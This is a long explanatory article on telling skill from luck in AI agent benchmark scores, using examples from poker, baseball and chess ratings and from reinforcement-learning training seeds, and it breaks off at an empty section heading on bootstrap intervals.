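# Separating skill from luck in the scores of AI agents

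## What an agent's score is made of

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as playing a hand of poker or fixing a bug in a codebase. Developers and buyers compare agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt. Chance affects most attempts, through the deal of the cards or randomness in the agent's own choices, so a score reflects both skill and luck. Poker researchers and machine-learning engineers have developed ways to separate the two, largely from older statistical methods.

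Suppose a company compares two coding agents without knowing that they are the same program sold under two names. It gives both agents the same 20 programming tasks, with one attempt per task, and the program has a 50% chance of solving each one. The first agent solves 12 and the other solves 9, so the company buys the first. Chance alone would produce a gap of three or more tasks in about 43% of such comparisons.

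### Skill, luck and the question asked

Most current agents consist of a language model and the software around it, which engineers call a scaffold or harness. The scaffold passes the model's outputs to tools and feeds the results back. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* both treat the model and scaffold together as the thing being tested.

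An agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. The environment is whatever the actions affect, such as a card table or a file system. It is stochastic if the same action in the same situation can lead to different results. A run is one complete attempt at a task, game or benchmark, and a seed is the number that fixes a program's random draws.

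An agent's skill is its expected score, the average it would reach over endlessly many runs with tasks and chance events drawn from a stated distribution. Its luck is the score it got minus that expected score, so luck averages zero by definition. This definition of skill ignores style, so an agent that gambles wildly is skilled if it comes out ahead on average. In poker, *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) similarly aims to estimate a player's expected winnings from a limited number of hands.

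The same accident can be luck for one question and part of skill for another, depending on the stated distribution. If a buyer wants to know how good a particular trained model is, the random draws made during its training are already fixed, so they count as part of its skill. If a researcher wants to know how good the training method is, those draws are luck, because another seed might have produced a better or worse model. In lecture notes on machine-learning experiments, Riddle (1999) explains that the experimenter has to run the learning algorithm several times to account for the randomness inside it, which a larger test set cannot do.

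Tasks raise the same issue. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider set of similar questions. According to *New Report*, a summary of that work by the US standards institute NIST, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. People usually want the generalized figure, but *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) allows a few exceptions, such as a driving-theory test with published questions or a famous open problem that matters for its own sake.

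The scaffold's effect on a score can also count as either skill or luck, depending on what is being compared. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated the reliability of public agent benchmarks, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things compared. Reliability was 0.935–0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.148–0.841 for the underlying models. If a model happens to work well in one scaffold, that benefits someone buying the combination but distorts a ranking of models.

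### Where chance comes in

Chance first enters an agent's score during training. A neural network typically starts with random weights and is trained on data in random order, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a different agent. Wang points out that some seeds can make training fail completely.

An agent's score also depends on which tasks are chosen. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a project on building agent benchmarks, the task accounted for 65–73% of the variation in scores on a group of companion benchmarks. An agent given easier tasks can score higher even if its policy is no better.

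The most familiar kind of luck is chance events in the environment, such as the shuffle of a deck or an overnight jump in a price. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists examples from software environments, including slow responses, caps on the number of requests, and unstable replies from outside services. The test machine also matters. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, recalibrated the limits on time, processor and memory for version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors as a result.

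The agent also adds randomness. A language model draws each token, or small piece of text, from a probability distribution, and one different token early on can change the rest of the attempt. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.000 in one run and 0.679 in another on the same task, although the testers had reset the software to an identical state. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it should always pick the most likely token, does not remove the randomness, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests still introduce differences. Bjarnason and colleagues ran an agent ten times at temperature zero on a set of 500 coding tasks and got scores from 19.8% to 25.2%. In poker the randomness is deliberate, since opponents can infer a player's cards if its bets follow a fixed rule.

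Where there are opponents, they bring policies with the same kinds of randomness, and an agent may also simply meet weak ones.

The last component of a score is the grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measured the grader's inconsistency separately from the agent's. When a language-model judge graded the same records of attempts three times, the success rates of two models had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. When the attempts were repeated instead, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70. Three repetitions give only rough estimates, but the judge seems to have been about as inconsistent as the agents. In *Benchmark Factory*, up to one in six verdicts changed between identical grading runs. These changes explained almost none of the variation in scores, while the choice of grader explained 11–24%.

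Such percentages can't be assumed to hold on other benchmarks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of score variance to run-to-run noise, whereas repeated grading accounted for a negligible share in *Benchmark Factory*. An experiment can measure a source of chance only if it lets that source vary, and the 54% figure comes from repeating whole attempts, not just the grading. That experiment also compared different agent configurations on only four tasks.

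### Standard error and the law of total variance

The variance of a set of scores is their mean squared distance from the average. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread in the same units as the scores. If an agent passes a task (scored 1) with probability p and otherwise fails (scored 0), the variance of its score is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5.

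The standard error is the typical distance between an estimated average and the true one. For n independent results, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of n. An agent that passes 50 of 100 tasks has a standard deviation of 0.5 per task, so its standard error is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so in this example it runs from about 40% to 60%. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Halving the standard error takes four times as many results.

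Comparisons are harder because both scores have error. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, on which a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. Two such models must differ by about 11 points to pass the conventional 5% significance test, if the analyst treats their results as independent.

Independence is where agent scores cause trouble. Ten runs on one task are not ten tasks. Write s for the score of agent a on task t in run r, p for that agent's average over runs on the task, and m for its average over tasks, which is its skill. With E standing for "the average of", the law of total variance gives

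Var(s) = Var(m) + E(Var(p | a)) + E(Var(s | a, t))

The term Var(m) is the spread of skill between agents. E(Var(p | a)) arises because some tasks are harder than others for a given agent, and E(Var(s | a, t)) arises because an agent does not always get the same result on the same task.

For a single agent only the task and run terms remain. Call them B, for between tasks, and W, for within tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of its average score over M tasks with N runs on each:

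Var(average) = (B + W/N) / M

Running each task more times shrinks only the W term, while adding tasks shrinks both terms. If we only want to measure the agent's performance on these tasks, the B term drops out and the variance is W/(NM).

One hypothetical agent always solves the same half of a set of 100 tasks and never solves the rest. A second agent solves each task half the time. Both have an expected score of 50%, but the first agent's variance is all between tasks (B = 0.25, W = 0) and the second's is all within tasks (B = 0, W = 0.25). New tasks come from a population in which the first agent can solve half.

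| Standard deviation of the score, in percentage points | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Same 100 tasks, run again | 0 | 5 |
| 100 new tasks, one run each | 5 | 5 |
| 100 new tasks, ten runs each | 5 | 1.6 |

A's total is the same on every run, so its score is exact for those 100 tasks. As an estimate of how A would do on tasks of that kind, however, it is as uncertain as B's single-run score, and rerunning the benchmark won't reduce that uncertainty. It takes a second run to tell the two agents apart, because each passes about 50 tasks on a single run. A repeats its result on every task, whereas B gets the same result on only about half of them. Wang illustrates A's case with a model that always answers the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. A score of 52 wouldn't show that a rival is better, since a fresh draw of questions would move either score by about 5.

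Real agents fall between these extremes, and the usual mistake is to count every run as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, drawing each task's success probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.4825. Treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, while grouping them by task gave 0.073, almost three times as much. Counting only the variation between runs of the same task gave 0.020, which is the right standard error if the score is meant to describe only those 20 tasks. The figure of 0.025 was therefore too large for those 20 tasks and too small for tasks in general. Because uniformly drawn probabilities have a variance of 1/12, even unlimited runs on 20 tasks would leave a standard error of about 0.065.

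The formula assumes that runs are independent across tasks. This is reasonable for the agent's own sampling, but Wang notes that it fails for training seeds. An unlucky training seed can lower the agent's results on many tasks at once, and adding tasks does not average out that effect.

### Errors that do not average out

All of this concerns random error. The international vocabulary of measurement, from the standards committee JCGM, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging removes random error in the long run but does not reduce systematic error.

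Faulty tasks are the clearest example in agent testing. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Some have tests that require details the instructions never mention, so a correct solution fails every time. Others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, which is more than the roughly 70% that are sound, so they must be passing many broken ones too. Rerunning the benchmark many times would make the score more precise but would not correct either kind of error.

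Repeating a task can still help find such faults. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is most likely broken. Its guide also describes a model that "failed" a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

A benchmark's tasks are drawn at random, but only once, and every rerun uses the same draw. Within one benchmark, the resulting error behaves like systematic error, and only new tasks expose it. New tasks help only if they come from the right population. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

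### Which correction for which source

Extra testing helps most when it reduces the largest source of error, and adding more tasks does not always do that. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, each model had run in only a few scaffolds. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097.

| Source of error | What to do about it |
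|---|---|
| Training seed | Train several agents from different seeds and test each one |
| Choice of tasks | Add tasks; give competing agents the same tasks and average the differences |
| Chance events in the environment | Replay the same events for every agent; subtract the luck that known odds reveal; score the decisions instead of the outcomes |
| The agent's own sampling | Run each task several times |
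| Opponents | Let every agent face the same opponents; correct for random actions by players whose strategy the tester knows |
| Inconsistent grading | Grade each recorded attempt more than once, with more than one grader |
| Events that happen only once, as in markets and forecasting | Lengthen the record and compare agents over the same dates and questions |
| Faulty tasks or a biased grader | Audit and repair them; repetition will not help |

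## Estimating how much of the spread between agents is luck

If analysts can work out how much variance luck alone would produce, they can split the variance of many agents' scores into skill and luck, even though they can't split a single score this way. Sports statisticians do this for teams and players, and the same arithmetic works for AI agents.

### Subtracting the luck variance

The method rests on one equation, which holds when luck is unrelated to skill:

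observed variance = true variance + luck variance

The true variance, Var(m) in the earlier formula, is the variance of skill among the competitors. To estimate it, the analyst calculates the variance of the observed scores and subtracts the luck variance, which is estimated from a model of chance. The reliability is the true variance divided by the observed variance. It is 1 if luck plays no part and 0 if luck accounts for all the observed variance.

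The usual model of chance in a sports league is a coin toss. If every team had an even chance in each of its n games, the variance of win rates would be 0.25/n. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, describe how the writer Michael Mauboussin estimated luck's share of the variance in a season's win rates by dividing 0.25/n by the observed variance. A baseball team plays 162 games, so luck gives its win rate a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. In the seasons that Gilbert and Wells studied, an American football team played 16 regular-season games, so the standard deviation was 12.5 points.

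Major League Baseball provides a good worked example. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) uses data on 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. A player's batting average is his hits divided by these "at-bats". The 18 averages ranged from 0.156 to 0.400, with a mean of 0.265.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
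| Observed variance | Variance of the 18 averages | 0.00485 |
| Luck variance | 0.265 × 0.735 / 45 | 0.00433 |
| True variance | 0.00485 − 0.00433 | 0.00052 |
| Reliability | 0.00052 / 0.00485 | 0.11 |

By this estimate, luck produced 89% of the variance. The standard deviation of the players' true averages is about 0.023, a third of the observed 0.070.

Eighteen players are too few for a precise answer, and a 95% confidence interval for the reliability runs from zero to about 0.6. With so few players, the subtraction can even give a negative number, in which case the analyst treats the true variance as zero. Efron and Morris also list each player's average for the rest of the season, so the early estimate can be checked. The same subtraction on those later averages gives a true variance of about 0.0007, which is reasonably close.

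Reliability depends on the amount of data as well as the players. After 450 at-bats, the luck variance would be a tenth of what it is after 45, and the reliability would be about 0.54.

### Regression to the mean and shrinkage

A competitor with an unusually high score has probably had good luck as well as skill. Luck in new results averages zero, so those results tend to be closer to the group's mean. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* (Albert, 2024) recounts Morris's calculation for a baseball team that wins 58.5% of its games. Even if its ability stays the same, the team has a 74% chance of doing worse the next season. About the same share of division winners declined in the seasons from 1987 to 1996.

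Since raw scores exaggerate the differences between competitors, pulling each score toward the mean gives better estimates. This is known as shrinkage, and the James–Stein estimator is a simple way to do it:

estimate = mean + c × (score − mean)

c = 1 − (k − 3) × luck variance / S

Here k is the number of competitors and S is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and their mean. With k − 1 in place of k − 3, c would equal the reliability in the table. Efron and Morris use k − 3 because it makes the subtracted fraction an unbiased estimate of luck's share of the variance. With only 18 players, this change raises c from 0.11 to 0.21.

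The estimator therefore keeps about a fifth of each player's distance from the mean. Roberto Clemente had the highest early average, and the estimator lowers it from 0.400 to 0.290. Efron and Morris compared the raw and shrunken averages with the players' batting averages over the rest of the season. The shrunken averages were closer for 15 of the 18 players, and in Albert's summary the total squared error fell from 0.077 to 0.022.

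Clemente, one of the three exceptions, finished the season at 0.346, slightly nearer to his raw average than to his shrunken estimate. His earlier seasons had already shown that he was an exceptional hitter. Efron and Morris also tried a version that limits how far any one estimate can move. With one choice of limit, it estimated Clemente's average at 0.334 and reduced the total error a little further. Shrinkage uses the group's results as evidence about each member, so it can mislead when one member is known to be different, such as an AI agent built on a much stronger model than its rivals.

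If every competitor has the same amount of data, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. If the amounts differ, it can, because the estimator shrinks scores more when they are based on less data. Efron and Morris found this in a second example, the infection rates of 36 cities in El Salvador. An agent that leads a table after a handful of runs can likewise drop below one with a slightly lower score and hundreds of runs.

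### Do good results persist?

A persistence test checks whether those who performed well on one set of results also perform well on another. Only skill carries over between the two sets. The test needs no model of chance, which helps in poker tournaments, where the variance due to luck is hard to calculate.

Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, applied it to the 2010 World Series of Poker, a series of 57 tournaments with entry fees from $1,000 to $50,000. They classed players as highly skilled if they were on any of six lists that could be drawn up before the series began. Of the 32,496 entrants, 720 met this criterion. The table shows each group's return on investment, which is its profit or loss as a percentage of its entry fees. The right-hand column excludes the Main Event, which accounted for 36% of all the money players paid in.

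| Group | All tournaments | Without the Main Event |
|---|---|---|
| *BLUFF* magazine's top 250 | 36.3% | 3.2% |
| PokerPages.com's top 250 | 29.0% | 14.2% |
| *Card Player* magazine's top 250 | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| World Poker Tour's Player of the Year ranking | 18.8% | 12.4% |
| Top 250 money winners of the 2009 series | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Winners of any earlier World Series event | −14.3% | −16.3% |
| On at least one list | 30.5% | 9.8% |
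| On no list | −15.6% | −13.8% |

Players as a whole lost 7.5%, because the organisers keep part of the fees.

A rough calculation from the standard deviations in Levitt and Miles's tables gives the listed players' return a standard error of a little over 20 percentage points. The 46-point gap in returns between listed and unlisted players is therefore only about two standard errors, so Levitt and Miles's description of it as highly significant seems too strong. The returns are this uncertain because a few enormous prizes dominate them. The winner of the Main Event alone got nearly $9 million. The frequency with which players won any prize is steadier evidence. Listed players won one 12% more often than average over 8,850 entries, which is nearly four standard errors more than chance would produce.

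The past winners did about as badly as the players on no list. Winning a single tournament takes a lot of luck, and some of those wins may be many years old, so a past win is weak evidence of current skill. Players on the magazine and website rankings did better. Levitt and Miles note that any such classification is imperfect, so the measured gap underestimates the real one.

Levitt and Miles looked at pairs of one listed and one unlisted player in the same tournament. The listed player finished higher in 54.9% of the pairs they could compare. For comparison, Major League Baseball teams that had reached the previous year's playoffs won 55.7% of their games against teams that had not. According to *Beyond Chance* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015), an earlier study by Croson, Fishman and Pope found that skill differences among high-finishing poker players were similar to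 those among professional golfers. Levitt and Miles object that this study included only players who had finished near the top. Players who gamble for first place either go out early and are missing from such data, or reach the final stages with many chips and look better than they are.

### Comparing luck across games

Ratings make it possible to compare whole games. In the Elo system, which chess uses, the expected score E of player i against player j depends on the difference between their ratings R. After each game the rating moves toward the result:

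E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ri − Rj)/400))

new Ri = Ri + k × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and k sets how far one result can move a rating. For each game, Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler chose the k that best predicted the results. They then used the standard deviation of the players' ratings as their measure of skill. When ratings are far apart, the better player usually wins.

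Heidelberg University's press release *Skat and Poker* (2020) summarizes a study of more than four million online games. The standard deviation of player ratings was over 170 points for chess but no more than 30 for poker and for skat, a German card game. When the researchers replaced half of the chess results with coin tosses, the standard deviation fell to 45. Poker and skat were below that level, so the researchers concluded that both are more than half luck. A player who is one standard deviation better than an opponent wins about 73% of the time at chess, and about 54% of the time in a game where the standard deviation is 30 points. But after about 100 games, a poker player with that advantage has a 75% chance of being ahead.

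Whether results are "more than half luck" depends on whether luck is measured by number of games or by share of variance. If a coin decides half of all games, every player's expected margin is halved, and the variance that comes from skill falls to a quarter, because variance is a squared quantity. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (Cloud and Laber, 2020) derives this result for a toy game. So the chess data with coin tosses are half skill by number of games, but less than half skill by share of variance.

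The format of a game also affects how much of the spread is luck. Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, applied the same method to two-player online matches. The ratings had a standard deviation of 22.9 in ordinary Texas Hold'em, but only 5.4 in "hyper turbo" matches, which start with a third of the chips and allow less time per decision. To have a 75% chance of being ahead of a player near the bottom of the ratings, a player near the top needs 5 matches in the ordinary format and 59 in the fast one. Someone testing AI agents can therefore save many games by choosing a format with more decisions per game.

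Gilbert and Wells measure luck in a single game with a different model. Each player's performance is their skill plus a random fluctuation with a variance of 1, and the better performance wins. If skill has variance v among the players, luck's share of the variance in performance is 1/(1 + v). The model accounts for some players having faced stronger opponents, which a comparison of raw win rates does not.

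| Game and players | Luck's share in one game |
|---|---|
| Go, professionals | 0.59 |
| Chess, top players | 0.64 |
| American football (NFL) | 0.62–0.75 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 0.68–0.76 |
| *Seasons*, a board game, experienced online players | 0.82 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 0.86–0.88 |
| Baseball (MLB) | 0.90 |
| *Race for the Galaxy*, a card game, experienced online players | 0.998 |

American football has the smallest share of luck of the four team sports here, but Mauboussin put it among the luckier ones because he measured whole seasons and the football season is short. A published luck share therefore means little unless the reader knows how many games it covers.

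### The intraclass correlation for AI agents

With AI agents there is no need to assume a coin toss, because a tester can run each task repeatedly and measure how much the results vary. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* summarises such measurements with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = B / (B + W)

As before, B is the variance between tasks and W the variance between runs of the same task. An ICC near 1 means the agent nearly always gets the same result on a given task. The study used all three difficulty levels of GAIA, whose questions call for reasoning and tools, and a random 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. It mostly used 64 runs per question, and another language model marked the answers. The table shows the GAIA results for two OpenAI models with web search, tested in October 2025. The last column is calculated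 from the published B and ICC.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.08 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.05 |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.06 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.06 |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.04 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.09 |

The study treats a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent, but its level 3 results show that this can be wrong. GPT-5 has twice the ICC of GPT-4o there, even though its results on a given question vary more from run to run. GPT-4o consistently fails nearly every question, which leaves little variance between questions and makes its ICC low.

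The study's FRAMES results are a counterexample to its further advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises with it. With web search, GPT-5 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o 63.5%, but GPT-5 had the lower ICC, at 0.496 against 0.735. With 64 runs per question, the standard error of the accuracy difference on these 50 questions is about 0.7 points, so run-to-run luck cannot explain a gap of almost 14 points.

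The study also recommends running hard tasks at least 32 times, largely because of how it estimates B. It uses the variance of the observed task averages, which still contain some luck. With N runs per task, that luck adds W/N to the estimate. For GPT-4o on level 3, the published ICC falls from 0.382 with four runs to 0.304 with 64. Subtracting W/N, as one subtracts the luck variance of batting averages, changes these figures to about 0.27 and 0.30, which removes most of the drift.

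The ICC describes a single agent, so assessing a ranking requires the variance between agents, which can be calculated from the FRAMES results. Eight combinations of model and search tool had accuracies from 34.2% to 77.3%, with a variance of 0.0247. W averaged 0.078 across the eight, so a single run through the 50 questions has a luck variance of 0.078/50, or about 0.0016. If each combination were run once, the reliability of the ranking would be 0.0247/(0.0247 + 0.0016), or 0.94. This figure accounts for luck between runs but not for the choice of questions.

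### When the competitors are evenly matched

The reliability of 0.94 holds only for that group of eight agents, so one run may not be enough to compare a different group. Four of the eight (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o with search, and two Claude 4.5 models) had accuracies between 62.3% and 68.4%. The same calculation for those four alone would give a reliability of about 0.34, because their differences in skill are much smaller, while the questions and the amount of luck are almost the same.

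Human competitions show the same effect. By Gilbert and Wells's measure, chess between top players is 64% luck, although few people would call it a game of chance. Mauboussin calls this the paradox of skill: as all the players get better, they also become more alike, so luck accounts for more of the results. This may also explain why Lambrecht found that ratings in fast poker varied slightly less at $60 a match than at $3.50 (standard deviations of 4.8 and 5.4), since weak players probably avoid the expensive tables.

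Some critics take this as a reason to reject the whole approach. The statistician Rick Schoenberg, in a book excerpt reprinted in Andrew Gelman's blog post *Luck vs. skill in poker*, points out that Olympic sprinters finish within hundredths of a second of each other, and nobody thinks the result is luck. This is a good argument against judging luck by the size of the gaps alone, but the variance method compares the gaps with the variation between repeated attempts. If a sprinter's times hardly vary from race to race, small gaps between sprinters can still be highly reliable.

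A reliability figure still depends on which agents were tested, which limits its use for other groups of agents. The standard error of a score, in percentage points, is easier to apply elsewhere because it does not depend on the other agents tested. A reader who knows that one run on those 50 FRAMES questions has a standard error of about 4 points can use it to compare any pair of similar agents, whether or not they appear in the original table.

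### Luck without chance events

Gilbert and Wells count players' own random choices as luck, along with outside events such as dice rolls and card deals. They reject the definition that counts only outside events because it would make rock-paper-scissors a game of pure skill, like chess. Beginners often beat experienced players at rock-paper-scissors, and the safest strategy is to choose each move with a probability of one third, which makes the result as random as a die roll.

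Cloud and Laber applied the narrower definition to about 150,000 poker hands played against DeepStack, a strong poker program. A testing algorithm played most of the hands, and people played the rest. Cloud and Laber used a neural network to estimate each player's average profit for any given set of cards, then compared the variance of those averages with the total variance of profit. For most players, the cards explained between 0% and 2% of the variance in profit.

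The measure captures only the average effect of the cards, so it doesn't show that a hand of poker is 98% skill. The same cards can win or lose a lot depending on the betting. In an extreme case from Cloud and Laber, a player and a machine play rock-paper-scissors, both choosing moves at random. Whatever the machine picks, the player's average result is zero, so the measure attributes none of the variance to the machine's moves, even though from the player's side the machine might as well be deciding everything by chance.

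Schoenberg prefers to divide the result of each hand into luck and skill. A player's equity is the pot multiplied by the chance of winning it if there were no more betting. Equity gained when cards are dealt counts as luck, and equity gained during betting counts as skill. He applied this to 27 televised hands in which Howard Lederer beat Dario Minieri. Minieri lost about 61,000 chips through luck and 13,500 through skill, so luck accounted for 82% of the result. In the first 19 hands, Minieri had gained about 20,800 chips through skill but was still down 2,800 overall.

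This method works for a single match and doesn't need a population of players. But Schoenberg and Gelman both acknowledge that it counts some luck as skill. If one player holds two aces and the other holds two kings, both will bet heavily, and the player with the aces gains equity with every bet without playing especially well. AIVAT, the poker estimator mentioned earlier, also corrects results hand by hand.

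### Ratings for games with luck

Ordinary Elo ratings use only the result of each game, so a win with a superb hand raises a rating as much as a win with a poor one. The luck averages out over many games, but until then it moves the ratings up and down. A smaller k reduces these swings, but it also makes the rating adjust more slowly when a player is better than the current rating.

Some researchers have adapted the formula instead. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (Edelkamp, 2021) bases a skat rating on the game's tournament scoring system, partly because the outcome depends on the deal. For rummy, *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games* (Chakraborty, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) replaces the win or loss with the points left in each player's hand at the end. It compares those points with a benchmark that depends on both players' ratings and the quality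 of their starting hands.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the system on six computer strategies, with 4,500 simulated games for each ordered pair. The ratings of the leading strategies fluctuated by a little over 3% of their average, compared with almost 5% under ordinary Elo. Both systems ranked the strategies similarly. A smaller k would also have made ordinary Elo steadier, so the steadier ratings don't prove that the method is better. The paper's reasoning requires the coefficient of the starting-hand correction to be positive, but the fitted value is −0.0127. Unless that is a misprint, the formula raises the expected score of the player with the worse hand.

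## Training seeds in reinforcement learning benchmarks

The calculations so far treat each agent as fixed, but the process that produces an agent is partly random. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to favor the actions that led to more reward. Researchers call the training method an algorithm.

### Why one trained agent is not enough

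*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) likens the two sources of variation between one algorithm's agents to nature (their random starting weights) and nurture (their experiences). An RL agent generates its own training data by acting, so early accidents can compound. One agent may stumble on the goal early and have successes to learn from, while another spends most of its training without any.

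The resulting differences can be large. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO agents failed. Only about a third of the score distributions were compatible with a normal curve. Many were lopsided, and some had two peaks.

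Testing one agent more thoroughly does not reveal any of this. Suppose a tester trains n agents with one algorithm and runs each of them N times on each of M fixed tasks. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, uses a variance formula that amounts to

Var(average) = T/n + I/(nM) + W/(nMN)

T is the variance between training seeds, and I is the extra variance from different seeds doing well on different tasks. W is again the variance between runs of the same agent on the same task. More runs shrink only the W term, and only more training seeds shrink T/n. With a single seed, the tester cannot estimate T, because every result comes from the same agent.

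Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of small neural network, one with a memory and one without, to pick up a red ball in a grid world, using 30 training seeds for each kind. Detecting a 5-point difference in success rates would take 43 seeds per kind if each agent played the 64 test maps once, and 36 if each agent played them three times. Evaluation noise mattered more for a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task. It accounted for 76% of the variation in that verdict, and replaying the same agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 with a memory.

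Variation between training runs matters for any claim about an algorithm, but not to the buyer of one finished agent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this distinction for language models, where test questions are repeated measurements of one trained policy and cannot replace repeated training. Error bars should be labeled because they look the same whether they come from repeated evaluation or repeated training. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) states that its standard deviations come from four rounds of evaluation, not from independent training runs.

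### Two warnings

The best-known demonstration is by Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and changed only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average. The two curves looked like the results of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016.

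Ten training runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and Henderson and colleagues report one of them. Their experiment therefore shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often. The result was still alarming, because hardly anyone used more than five seeds. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five or fewer.

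Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how often results from a small number of seeds are misleading. They studied Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent has only two to three hours of play to learn each game. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. Most published results were median scores across the games, from three or five training runs per game, with no measure of uncertainty.

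Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on each game, producing 13,000 agents. They repeatedly drew small sets of training runs from this pool to see what a typical paper might have reported. The median scores varied widely between sets, and several published medians were far from the value estimated from the full pool. Detecting that one algorithm was 25% better than another took about 25 training runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100.

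Two published rankings changed. Earlier papers had ranked an algorithm called OTR above another called DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER was better. CURL had also appeared to beat DER, but the two had been scored differently, an error that more seeds would not have exposed. The paper on CURL had reported a maximum over several evaluations, while DER's score came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it scored far above CURL's published result.

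The median over games is also biased when there are few training runs, and the size and direction of the bias depend on the algorithm. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs, while SPR's lead over its closest rival was about 0.08.

Practice has improved since then, though unevenly. The review *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) calls 5 to 20 seeds standard, based on an impression of the field rather than a count of papers. The confidence interval that Agarwal and colleagues recommended is one of the most popular measures of uncertainty, according to Tanaka and Mahmood. Studies that apply RL to language models often use only three seeds.

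### Choosing the number of seeds

A small pilot can show roughly how many seeds a comparison needs. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d, the formula that Reveron-Fonseca uses is

n = 7.85 × V / d²

V is the variance, from seed to seed, of the difference between the two algorithms' scores. If each algorithm's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the two sets of seeds are independent, V is 50. Each algorithm then needs 16 seeds to detect a gap of 5 points, 44 for a gap of 3, and 99 for a gap of 2. Giving both algorithms the same seed numbers may not help. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, the differences between scores paired by seed varied about as much as they would have with independent seeds.

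The formula assumes roughly normal scores, so it fails when an algorithm occasionally collapses. Patterson and colleagues trained the DQN algorithm on a simple navigation task where about 5% of the agents did very badly. At that rate, ten training runs have a 60% chance of including no failures, and without any, the average is too high and the interval too narrow. Patterson and colleagues found about 20 runs sufficient for accurate intervals in this case, but 20 runs would still include no failures 36% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

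Similar scores from the first few seeds are weak evidence that more seeds are unnecessary. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe RL, compared intervals from different numbers of seeds. On average, the interval shrank by more than half between two seeds and three, then by almost half between three and five. But on two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three agents happened to get similar scores.

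### Stratified bootstrap intervals

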